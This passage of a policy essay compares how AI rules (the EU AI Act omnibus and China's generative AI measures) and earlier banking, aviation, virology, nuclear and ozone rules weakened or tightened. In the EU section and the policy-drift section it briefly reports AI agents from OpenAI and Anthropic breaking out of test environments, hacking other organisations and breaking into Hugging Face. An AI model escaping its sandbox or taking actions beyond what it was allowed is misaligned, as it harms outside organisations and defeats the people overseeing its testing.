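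Other changes are harder to classify as weakening or strengthening the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that companies can process sensitive personal data in more situations to look for bias. This could make discrimination easier to detect, because an employer can't find out whether software unfairly rejects disabled applicants without knowing who is disabled. It also means more companies hold sensitive data that could leak. Orrick adds that the AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement, which could help in countries that have been slow to set up their own authorities.

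The ban on sexual images entered the negotiations after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of them in early 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents the ban as one of the amendment's main additions. It was politically easier to support than the high-risk duties because the harm was easy to understand and the victims were identifiable. Few respectable companies expected to make money from the product, so governments had little reason to fear that banning it would cost them investment.

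Time pressure also affected the bargaining. One round of negotiations failed in the spring, and legislators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Modulos' *EU AI Act Omnibus Published* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for stand-alone systems. Rejecting it would have caused confusion, because companies would have faced duties without the standards they needed. This helped supporters of a delay, but it also gave leverage to legislators who wanted the register and the ban, since the supporters of a delay had no time for a long argument.

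Companies probably benefited before any vote. From November 2025, compliance managers could see that the August deadline was likely to move and could justify spending their budgets on something else. Companies that had prepared on time paid for staff and audits that less careful competitors could put off. As a result, companies may be less inclined to believe the next deadline.

### What the EU did not postpone

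The EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reported that by early December the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as soon as that month. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

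Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and these models were being tested for hacking ability. If the exemption applies, a company could escape the Act at the stage when its model is least understood. The Commission can reply that a test is no longer internal once the model enters someone else's computers, and that some duties to assess and reduce risk apply throughout a model's development. The outcome may be a better indication of how strong these rules are than the maximum fine.

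Lindblom's theory could explain why the EU postponed the high-risk rules but not those for the most capable models. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, whose investment European governments need. The rules for the most capable models fall mainly on a few American companies. But those companies had the support of the Trump administration, which had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules it considered unfair. A simpler explanation is that the code of practice for general-purpose models was ready, while most of the high-risk standards were not. Both explanations fit the evidence. A case in which the standards were late but the affected firms were mostly foreign would help to choose between them.

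### China's rules on generative AI

China is a useful comparison because its leaders also depend on growth, even though they do not face competitive elections. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT surprised Chinese developers, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. Official unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3 per cent in June, and the final version of the rules followed in July.

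| | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing generative AI products, and using them to serve the public in China | Services to the public; research and internal use are exempt |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is truthful, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
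| After a model produces banned content | Retrain it within three months so that it does not happen again | Act promptly, for example by removing the content and retraining the model |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan in some cases | No separate fines; other laws apply, and officials can suspend a service |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must reflect "core socialist values" |

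No developer could have met some of the draft's demands. A language model trained on billions of web pages will contain some falsehoods, so its developer can't guarantee that every answer will be true. Replacing that guarantee with a duty to take effective measures corrected a mistake, but it also made it easier for companies to argue that they had done enough. The research exemption matters more for frontier AI, because a Chinese laboratory could train and use a very capable model internally without falling under these rules.

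The rules may have become softer because more government bodies signed them. The Cyberspace Administration, whose main concern is controlling information, had published the draft alone. Six other bodies, including the state economic planning agency and the science ministry, joined it for the final version, which gained articles encouraging innovation. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has described an unusually open debate in which Chinese academics and companies criticised the draft. The companies also had allies inside the government whose job was to promote growth.

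The parts that protect the Communist Party's control of information survived. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people still had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Concern for growth seems to weaken a rule mainly where the government cares less about the rule's purpose.

Later measures restored some of the detail. A technical document of early 2024 required providers to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to show that at least 90 per cent of sampled answers were acceptable. It also required a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, of which it had to refuse at least 95 per cent when tested. These thresholds are demanding but achievable, unlike a guarantee of truth. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered with the national authorities. Since September 2025 providers have had to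 label AI-generated content, and in December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions.

China has been slower with broader legislation. The State Council, its cabinet, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promises support for AI research and better monitoring of AI's risks. Chinese regulators have tightened control over what AI services show the public while putting off a general law that might restrict development.

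### Policy drift and the cost of delay

Postponing a rule does further harm when the thing it regulates is changing. The political scientist Jacob Hacker made the idea of policy drift prominent in a 2004 article on the American welfare state. Critics had mostly failed to repeal social programmes, but the programmes protected people less and less because jobs became less secure and families changed while the rules stayed much the same. Opponents could weaken the programmes without winning a vote by blocking updates, which is easier in a system with many decision points. Drift can therefore be a deliberate strategy, although it looks like inaction.

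A delayed rule can start to drift before it takes effect. If some ability doubles at a steady rate, the amount by which it grows during a delay is:

growth = 2^(length of delay ÷ doubling time)

The evaluation group METR measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In March 2025 METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 update that used more tasks, it estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023.

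| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 6.9 times |
| 16 months | 4.9 times | 13 times |

Suppose officials design a safety test for models that can handle ten-hour tasks, and the test becomes compulsory 16 months late. By then, models would handle tasks of about 49 hours at the slower rate and about 130 hours at the faster rate. A test of whether a model can carry out one step of a cyberattack would be of little use if the model could run the whole attack.

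The same arithmetic supports the industry's complaint about reviews. At the faster rate, a 90-day hold means that customers use a model while the developer has one with a horizon 1.6 times as long, compared with 1.2 times for a 30-day hold. Rapid progress increases the drawbacks of both holding back a model and postponing a law, so someone who cites the speed of AI to oppose holds should also take the drawbacks of postponing laws seriously.

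These multipliers measure ability rather than danger, so a model with a horizon 13 times as long is not 13 times as likely to cause a disaster. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time may be useless for work that one error can ruin. The trend could also slow. A delay can improve a rule if officials use the time to replace an outdated test, but postponement does not require them to.

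The calculation suits frontier rules much better than rules on hiring software. Frontier rules concern what the most capable models can do, so their tests and thresholds go out of date as those capabilities change. The harm from biased hiring software depends mainly on how many people it judges and how often it judges them unfairly. If such software screens a million applicants a month and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of them, each month of delay means 20,000 wrongful rejections, and a 16-month delay means 320,000. The total grows faster if more employers adopt the software, but improvements in models' programming ability do not make it double every few months. The method of checking for bias also lasts, because comparing the rejection rates of men and women works as well on a new model as on an old one.

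The EU's 16-month postponement therefore applies mostly to rules whose delay does harm at a steady rate. By this measure, its more harmful delay was the year from August 2025, when developers of general-purpose models had duties that the Commission could not enforce. At METR's faster rate, the time horizon of the best models would have grown almost sevenfold in that year. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face shortly before that year ended.

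## Historical comparisons

Most AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured their results, but rules in other fields have longer records. Rules for banking, aviation and pathogen research ended up weaker than their sponsors intended. US nuclear power rules grew stricter, and the ozone treaty started weak but became strong.

### The Volcker rule

In January 2009 Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed banning banks from trading on their own account, known as "proprietary trading", and keeping them out of hedge funds and private equity funds. He wanted to stop banks from making risky trades with taxpayer backing, because a bank keeps the profit if the trades succeed, but the government may have to rescue it if they fail.

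The Obama administration at first resisted a ban on proprietary trading by banks. Krawiec and Liu recount in *The Volcker Rule* that the Treasury's 89-page plan for financial reform contained one sentence on the subject, and that senior officials thought a ban unnecessary. Obama adopted the ban in January 2010 as a concession to critics on the left, who considered the plan too soft on banks. Later concessions weakened it. Institutional Investor's *Financial Reform Bill a Real Piece of Work* describes late-night deals in Congress just before the bill passed, and the final Dodd-Frank Act let banks invest up to 3 per cent of their core capital in the funds that Volcker wanted to bar them from.

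The Act also allowed banks to keep trading for certain purposes, including "market making", which means holding securities so that customers can always buy or sell. A bank may buy $50 million of bonds because it expects customers to want them next week, but not because it expects their price to rise. Five agencies had to write rules to tell the two kinds of purchase apart, mostly from evidence about what the trader intended.

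The law professor Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, counted who met the agencies between July 2010, when Obama signed the Act, and October 2011, when the agencies published a proposal:

| Who met the agencies | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Banks, asset managers, insurers and other financial firms | 351 |
| Law firms representing them | 35 |
| Industry trade groups and lobbyists | 32 |
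| Public-interest, labour and research groups | 19 |
| The rule's two Senate sponsors, and Volcker | 12 |

The financial industry and its lawyers account for 93.1 per cent of these contacts. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, almost as many as the 31 in the last two rows combined. The totals overstate the number of separate meetings, because many included several organisations and each counted as a contact. One trade association's meeting with the Securities and Exchange Commission included 27 financial firms. But nearly all the public-interest contacts were group meetings too, and Goldman Sachs's chief executive met the commission's chair with no other firm present.

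Krawiec thought hedge funds might support a ban on competitors with cheap government backing. Instead, they asked for a narrow interpretation of the ban, partly because they wanted banks to keep investing in them. Officials therefore heard from no well-informed business with a reason to dispute the banks' account. Members of the public wrote in, but about 91 per cent of the roughly 8,000 letters were copies of one form letter. The letters individuals wrote themselves averaged 86 words and gave the agencies almost nothing they could use to define market making.

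Krawiec does not claim that the meetings changed the rule. Another 947 meetings took place between the proposal and the final version in December 2013, and the public-interest groups' share rose to about 11 per cent. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* concluded that the reformers "made a real difference" despite being heavily outnumbered, and that the final text would improve banking if officials enforced it properly.

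Banks then got until July 2017 to give up some of their older fund holdings. Volcker asked whether they had learned that "lobbying is eternal" and were hoping to get the law changed before the deadline. The agencies later loosened the rule. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Volcker Rule Overhaul Proposal* (2018) describes a plan to presume that banks with less than $1 billion in trading assets were complying. The 2019 revision reserved the heaviest compliance duties for banks with more than $20 billion, the threshold in GlobalCapital's *Volcker rule undergoes slimming regime*. The lighter duties for smaller banks are easy to defend, because six banks held more than three-quarters of the banking system's trading assets. Requiring small banks to prove they weren't trading houses added legal costs without making anyone safer.

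The evidence on what the rule achieved is mixed. Keppo and Korte (2018), in *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, found that after the announcement, affected banks cut their trading books relative to total assets by 2.34 per cent more than other banks did. Their overall risk did not fall, because they made their other assets riskier. Later data are more favourable. Before the agencies finished the rule, large banks' trading profits rose and fell with the stock market, and afterwards that exposure disappeared. The rule may also have had a drawback. Money and Banking's *The Costs of Inefficient Regulation* cites research by Bao, O'Hara and Zhou, who found that dealers became less willing to make markets in corporate bonds during periods of stress, when sellers most need dealers.

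AI rules contain similar distinctions based on purpose, such as the EU's exemption for research and testing. But bank supervisors have advantages that AI regulators lack. Examiners work inside the largest banks, every trade leaves a record of its price, and a bank that loses its deposit insurance cannot stay in business. If the agencies still struggled to identify a forbidden trade, an AI regulator would probably find it even harder to identify a forbidden purpose.

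### The Basel III endgame

The weakening of a rule is easier to see in bank capital, because a single number describes most of it. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. A bank with $100 in loans, funded by $90 of deposits and $10 of capital, can lose $10 before depositors are at risk. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, regulators from the main financial centres agreed on tougher capital standards, known as Basel III. The US version of the last part of these standards is called the "endgame".

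| Version | Change in required core capital | Banks the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | +16% | All affected bank holding companies |
| September 2024 revision | +9% | The eight largest and most complex |
| March 2026 proposals | −2.4% | The largest and most international |
| March 2026, with changes to stress tests | −4.8% | The largest and most international |

The increases in the table are percentages of the existing requirement, so a bank that had to hold capital worth 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets would have needed 11.6 per cent under the first proposal. The rows cover different groups of banks, so the fall from 16 to 9 per cent only roughly measures how much the proposal was weakened. Press reports put the original increase for the eight largest banks at about 19 per cent, which makes the first reduction larger than the table suggests.

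In 2023, a few months after several regional banks failed, US regulators proposed stronger capital requirements for banks with $100 billion or more in assets (Federal Reserve, *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements*, 2023). Banks campaigned against the proposal, partly through television advertisements. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, announced a revision. In *The Next Steps on Capital*, Barr (2024) explained that capital costs banks more than debt and that they can pass the cost on to borrowers. The revision lowered the requirements for mortgages, after warnings about first-time buyers, and exempted banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets from most of the new rules. Schroeder, in *Fed's Barr unveils sweeping bank capital plan changes after pushback, delays*, described the revision as a concession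 to banks that had lobbied aggressively.

By the third version, Donald Trump had returned to office and Michelle Bowman had replaced Barr as head of supervision. In a memo, Aiken, Barger and colleagues' *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026), the Federal Reserve's staff calculated that the Basel rules themselves would still raise capital requirements by 1.4 per cent. But a separate cut in the surcharge on the biggest banks would lower them by 3.8 per cent, and changes to the annual stress tests would lower them by another 2.4 per cent.

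Barr, still a member of the board, voted against all three proposals. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he counted more than 20 material departures from the international standard, all of which lower capital requirements. One concerns banks that use their own models to estimate the risk of their trading. The international agreement has a floor based on a standard formula, so that a bank can't shrink its requirement too far with an optimistic model. The American proposal drops the floor and uses the formula as a ceiling, so a bank may use whichever figure is lower, its model's or the formula's. Barr accepted that one could perhaps rationalise each departure on its own, but thought that together they made the framework much weaker.

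The staff had reasonable arguments too. Large banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, adding over $1 trillion, and some rules counted the same risk twice, in the capital formula and in the stress tests. The surcharge had also tightened by itself, because it depends partly on a bank's size in dollars, so economic growth alone could move a bank into a higher band. Barr had planned to correct for this policy drift toward strictness in 2024, but in 2026 he objected to the size and method of the correction.

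Barr valued the surcharge cut at $33 billion. At that rate, his planned 9 per cent increase would have added about $78 billion in capital at roughly the same banks, and the 4.8 per cent reduction removes about $42 billion. On 1 December Bowman told Congress she expected the Federal Reserve to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). In *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, the Congressional Research Service estimates that the rules and other recent changes together would reduce a slightly broader measure of required capital by 5.6 to 7.9 per cent, depending on the type of bank.

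The proposal clearly moved towards the industry's position, and the industry clearly campaigned deliberately for this, as Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires. But economists disagree about how much capital is best for the public, and an election between the second and third versions changed who ran the agency. Lobbying is a likely cause of the first retreat, but the appointment of officials who already favoured lighter rules may be enough to explain the second.

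The comparison with AI breaks down because nobody can express the strictness of a safety framework as a percentage. Anyone can see that 16 became 9 and then −4.8, but AI policy could weaken by as much without a dissenting official being able to put a figure on it.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A new airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so for decades it has let employees of the manufacturers do some of the checking on its behalf. In theory, the agency checks the new and dangerous features itself and delegates the routine ones. In 2009 it began letting Boeing select and manage these employees. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

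The FAA delegated a growing share of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency at first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the MAX met safety rules, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

One new feature of the Boeing 737 MAX was software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could activate it repeatedly. Boeing originally described MCAS to the FAA as a modest system for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, two MAX aircraft crashed after bad sensor readings set off the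 software, killing 346 people.

In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee published findings that blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds, but the company had known since 2012 that one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator, with results the pilot called catastrophic. Of the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf and answered a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent reported undue pressure.

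In February 2021, the inspector general concluded that the FAA had misunderstood MCAS even though it and Boeing had followed the established certification process. A year earlier, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had reviewed the same process and recommended keeping delegation. The safety record gives that recommendation some support, since US airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash while manufacturers did much of the checking. Delegation appears to have worked well for well-understood parts but badly for MCAS, which was new and whose importance only Boeing could see.

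Boeing was under commercial pressure throughout the project. It was losing orders to a new Airbus model and had promised airlines that pilots could switch to the MAX without costly simulator training. Describing a new system prominently in the manual would have endangered that promise. Congress also passed a law, which Boeing had lobbied for, that encouraged the FAA to delegate more. Trump signed it less than four weeks before the first crash.

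After the crashes, regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States. In December 2020 Congress reversed direction by requiring the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and to review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions on critical systems. The FAA also took back the final inspection of each new MAX, but in September 2025 it began returning some of those inspections to Boeing, on alternating weeks.

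Like Boeing, AI developers test their own products and know which features are new. But the FAA could keep the MAX from carrying passengers by withholding its certificate, a power most AI regulators lack. Investigators could recover flight recorders and trace both crashes to the same software within months, and airlines could park every plane. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no authority can take every copy out of use. Aviation also had decades of agreed standards, from which Boeing departed, while AI testers are still working out what counts as an adequate test.

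### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them more dangerous to people, work often called gain-of-function research. In 2011 two teams reported making a deadly bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hoped such work would show which natural strains to watch, while critics feared an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

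In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework. A committee in the department would weigh risks and benefits before the government funded work expected to create or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". The framework applied only if the original pathogen was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Vaccine development and the collection of natural samples did not count as enhancement.

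The committee saw only the projects that the funding agency, in practice the NIH, sent it. By January 2023 it had reviewed three. It approved the first two, both on bird flu, without announcing the approvals, and the public learned of them from the magazine *Science*.

Three projects in five years is inconclusive evidence that the rule barely operated, because few laboratories do such work and some scientists may have dropped risky proposals, expecting a review. How the NIH chose which projects to refer is better evidence. The Government Accountability Office found in January 2023 that the framework didn't explain when an agency should "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment would produce a dangerous virus. The NIH had also decided not to refer a grant under which the Wuhan Institute of Virology made hybrid bat coronaviruses, because nobody had shown that the original viruses infected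 people. Yet part of the work's purpose was to find out whether such viruses might infect human cells. The hybrids were too distantly related to the virus behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.

No company gained much from this, so it is not capture in the usual sense. A narrow definition weakened the policy, as did giving the first decision to an agency whose main job is to fund research. The officials who made that decision came from the same profession as the applicants, as in Kwak's account of banking regulators.

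In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an order to replace it. The order cut off funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. That summer the NIH flagged dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis that many microbiologists regarded as routine. The new policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. In a little over a decade the field went from a pause to a light review and back to a pause, and researchers and their critics never agreed on a definition.

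Writers on AI risk have used gain-of-function research policy mostly to test whether governments learn from disasters. The best-known argument is in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares doubted the common hope that a serious but survivable AI accident would lead governments to act. He argued that COVID-19 had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments had still not banned gain-of-function research, so they were unlikely to manage the harder problem of coordinating on AI.

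The argument has some force, but COVID-19 was an ambiguous warning. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, so officials who did nothing could say that nobody had shown the research was to blame. The clearer warnings of 2014 involved no deaths, yet they led to a funding pause within months. A crackdown followed the pandemic three years after Soares dismissed the prospect, but it came from a president who was already convinced of the laboratory theory, and it included no workable rule. To be effective, a warning seems to need an undisputed cause and a policy that someone has already drafted.

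Anthropic modelled the AI Safety Levels in its 2023 scaling policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The resemblance is loose, because a biosafety level describes precautions for a known organism, while an AI developer often has to choose precautions before it knows what a model can do. The US government also pays for much of the riskiest virology and can stop it by withholding grants, whereas investors and customers pay for frontier AI.

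### Nuclear power

US nuclear regulation began under the Atomic Energy Commission, which also had the job of promoting nuclear power, the arrangement that critics of capture most dislike. In 1974 Congress split the commission up and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which was supposed to be concerned only with safety.

Rules for US nuclear plants had begun to tighten before 1979. A court ruled in 1971 that the Atomic Energy Commission had to study each plant's environmental effects seriously, and opponents learned to use hearings and lawsuits to delay construction. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no detectable deaths, but the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, stopped issuing licences for a time and ordered many changes, including to plants already under construction. Builders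 sometimes had to tear out finished pipes and cables while paying double-digit interest on their loans.

The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that the 75 US reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 and ordered no more for about three decades. The two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at a cost of roughly $35 billion instead of $14 billion.

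Regulation only partly explains why nuclear plants became more expensive and many were cancelled. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and many cancellations came before Three Mile Island. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. Regulation can also raise soft costs, though, because rework required by a changed rule needs supervision. South Korea built reactors more cheaply over time by repeating a few standard designs.

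Nuclear regulation worked in nearly the opposite way from Oakland, where each missing agreement held up a programme. A reactor needed the regulator's agreement before it could operate, so every added decision point made the rules more restrictive in practice. Officials could expect to face a congressional committee if they approved a bad plant, but when they delayed a good one, they rarely heard from the people who would have used its electricity.

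US nuclear regulation has had mixed results. No member of the public has died from radiation in an accident at a US commercial plant, and the reactors became much more reliable, running at about 90 per cent of capacity compared with less than 60 per cent around 1980. But utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal, which by common estimates kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution. If the rules pushed utilities from reactors to coal, their strictness made energy as a whole more dangerous, even while making nuclear power safer.

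A strict regulator can still be lenient when the risk is serious. In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that its reactor could be inspected. The agency let it run until February 2002, and workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had largely driven the decision.

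Since 2024 the US government has tried to reverse the trend toward stricter nuclear regulation. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. Whether these changes dilute regulation or correct it depends on which of the old requirements prevented accidents.

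Both sides of the AI debate cite nuclear power. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), treated resistance to it as a catastrophic mistake caused by excessive caution. Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), listed it among valuable technologies that societies had slowed, against the common view that nobody can resist economic incentives. Both claims can be true. But a reactor takes years to build in one place and can't run without a licence. A law like SB 53, which mostly requires documents, can't block AI development in the same way, though a licensing system for frontier models might.

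### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

The United States entered treaty negotiations seeking to cut CFCs by about 95 per cent. The European Community, whose producers exported a lot of CFCs, wanted much smaller cuts. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the Community signed in September 1987, required a freeze and then a 50 per cent cut in five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It only froze the production and use of halons, fire-extinguisher chemicals that destroy even more ozone per molecule. Developing countries could delay compliance by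 ten years.

The Montreal Protocol was initially about half as strong as the United States had first demanded, but governments later strengthened it. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. They later added other chemicals, and in 2016 extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage ozone but do warm the climate.

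The treaty's procedure is part of the reason. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it. But governments can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical through an "adjustment". If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change then binds every party about six months later, without ratification. Under the formula from the Oakland study, if each of the treaty's 198 parties had a 99 per cent chance of ratifying a change, all of them would do so only about 14 per cent of the time. In practice, governments have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a country that holds out knows that the others could outvote it.

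The treaty also requires expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The technology panels included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who could report that a substitute worked in their own factories. Regulators often depend for technical knowledge on companies that want weaker rules, but a company that had already switched had no reason to help a competitor argue that switching was impossible.

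The Montreal Protocol's trade rules kept countries from profiting by staying out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, in time, sell to them, so a country outside the treaty would lose suppliers and customers. From 1990, a fund paid for by richer countries covered poorer countries' extra costs of switching away from CFCs. India and China, which had objected to the original terms, joined soon afterwards.

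Producers could profit from replacing CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had long argued that the evidence was too weak for regulation. By 1986 it favoured an international limit, partly because it expected that the United States would otherwise regulate alone and leave foreign rivals unregulated. In March 1988, after a new scientific review, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. DuPont acted in its own interest throughout, but after 1986 that interest was aligned with the treaty.

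Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. A United Nations-backed assessment published in January 2023 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Enforcement has also worked after a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and they later traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

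They could do this because CFCs have no natural source and drift into detectors around the world. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace, though a very large one uses a lot of electricity and chips. The economics differ even more. An AI developer can't replace its most capable models with a harmless product that does the same job, and those models are its main business rather than 2% of its sales.

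### What the cases have in common

| | Harm people could see | Substitutes | Number of firms | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | A financial crisis, then years without one | Other ways to take the same risks | Eight giants and thousands of smaller banks | Fast |
| Aircraft | Two crashes in five months | Airbus, with a long waiting list | One US maker of large airliners | Slow |
| Pathogen research | Laboratory accidents, and a disputed link to COVID-19 | Safer methods for some questions | A small number of laboratories | Fast |
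| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island, then Chernobyl | Coal and gas | Four main reactor makers, dozens of utilities | Slow |
| Ozone | The Antarctic ozone hole | New chemicals from the same companies | A handful of large producers | Slow |

Visible harm came before strict rules in all five fields, but it kept the rules strict in only some of them. Bank capital rules loosened once most people had stopped thinking about the crisis, and the FAA began returning inspections to Boeing six years after the second crash. The ozone hole, by contrast, stayed visible because it came back every spring and appeared in new satellite images each time.

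The availability of substitutes distinguishes the last two cases from the others better than any other factor in the table. Utilities could burn coal and refrigerator makers could buy a new chemical, so governments could impose strict rules without interrupting electricity or refrigeration. The quality of the substitute greatly affected the result but had little effect on whether the rules could tighten. The number of firms explains less. It helped that few companies made CFCs, but being the only American maker of large airliners gave one company more influence over its regulator.

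Frontier AI resembles the ozone case in having a few large producers, and it resembles banking and virology in how fast it changes. Its most general abilities have no good substitute, but narrower uses do. An employer barred from using a biased hiring tool can buy a better one or go back to human recruiters, so the EU's high-risk rules may be easier to tighten later than limits on the models themselves.

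Five cases can suggest how policies weaken, but not how often. Writers remember the Volcker rule and the 737 MAX because something went wrong. If 100 of every 1,000 regulations weakened badly, and historians wrote about 20 of those but only 2 of the 900 that held up, someone who read every history would conclude that 91 per cent of regulations fail, rather than 10 per cent. Nuclear power and the ozone treaty don't correct this bias, because people remember them for being unusual too. Estimating the real rate requires a list of rules drawn up before anyone knows how they turned out. Wagner and colleagues came closer to this when they examined 90 air-pollution rules from a single programme.

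## Whether weakening is a loss, and whether a weak law helps a strong one

The cases so far suggest an argument about tactics for anyone who wants strong AI laws:

1. Strong proposals for governing AI usually weaken before they take effect.
2. They weaken in predictable ways rather than at random.
3. The parts they lose would have provided much of the protection.
4. AI changes too fast for legislators to repair the damage later.
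5. Advocates should therefore plan for dilution from the start.

### How well the argument holds up

California, New York and Colorado all weakened their AI bills, and expectations for regulation fell elsewhere too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first global AI summit in 2023. The emerging consensus favors a much lighter requirement that developers publish and implement safety frameworks. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes state legislators who replaced broad bills that governors considered too onerous with narrower ones. But these are the bills that made the news, and the main federal bill became stronger between June and December 2026. A proper count would follow every AI bill introduced in a given year, but none seems to exist.

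Even if most ambitious bills weaken, the cause could be chance. Suppose bills range from 1 to 10 in strictness, and a bill that starts at 9 is equally likely to end at any score. It will end up weaker eight times out of ten, even without any pressure to weaken it. A bill that starts at 2 will end up stronger just as often. The evidence of systematic pressure would be stronger if moderate proposals also tended to weaken, or if different legislatures removed the same clauses.

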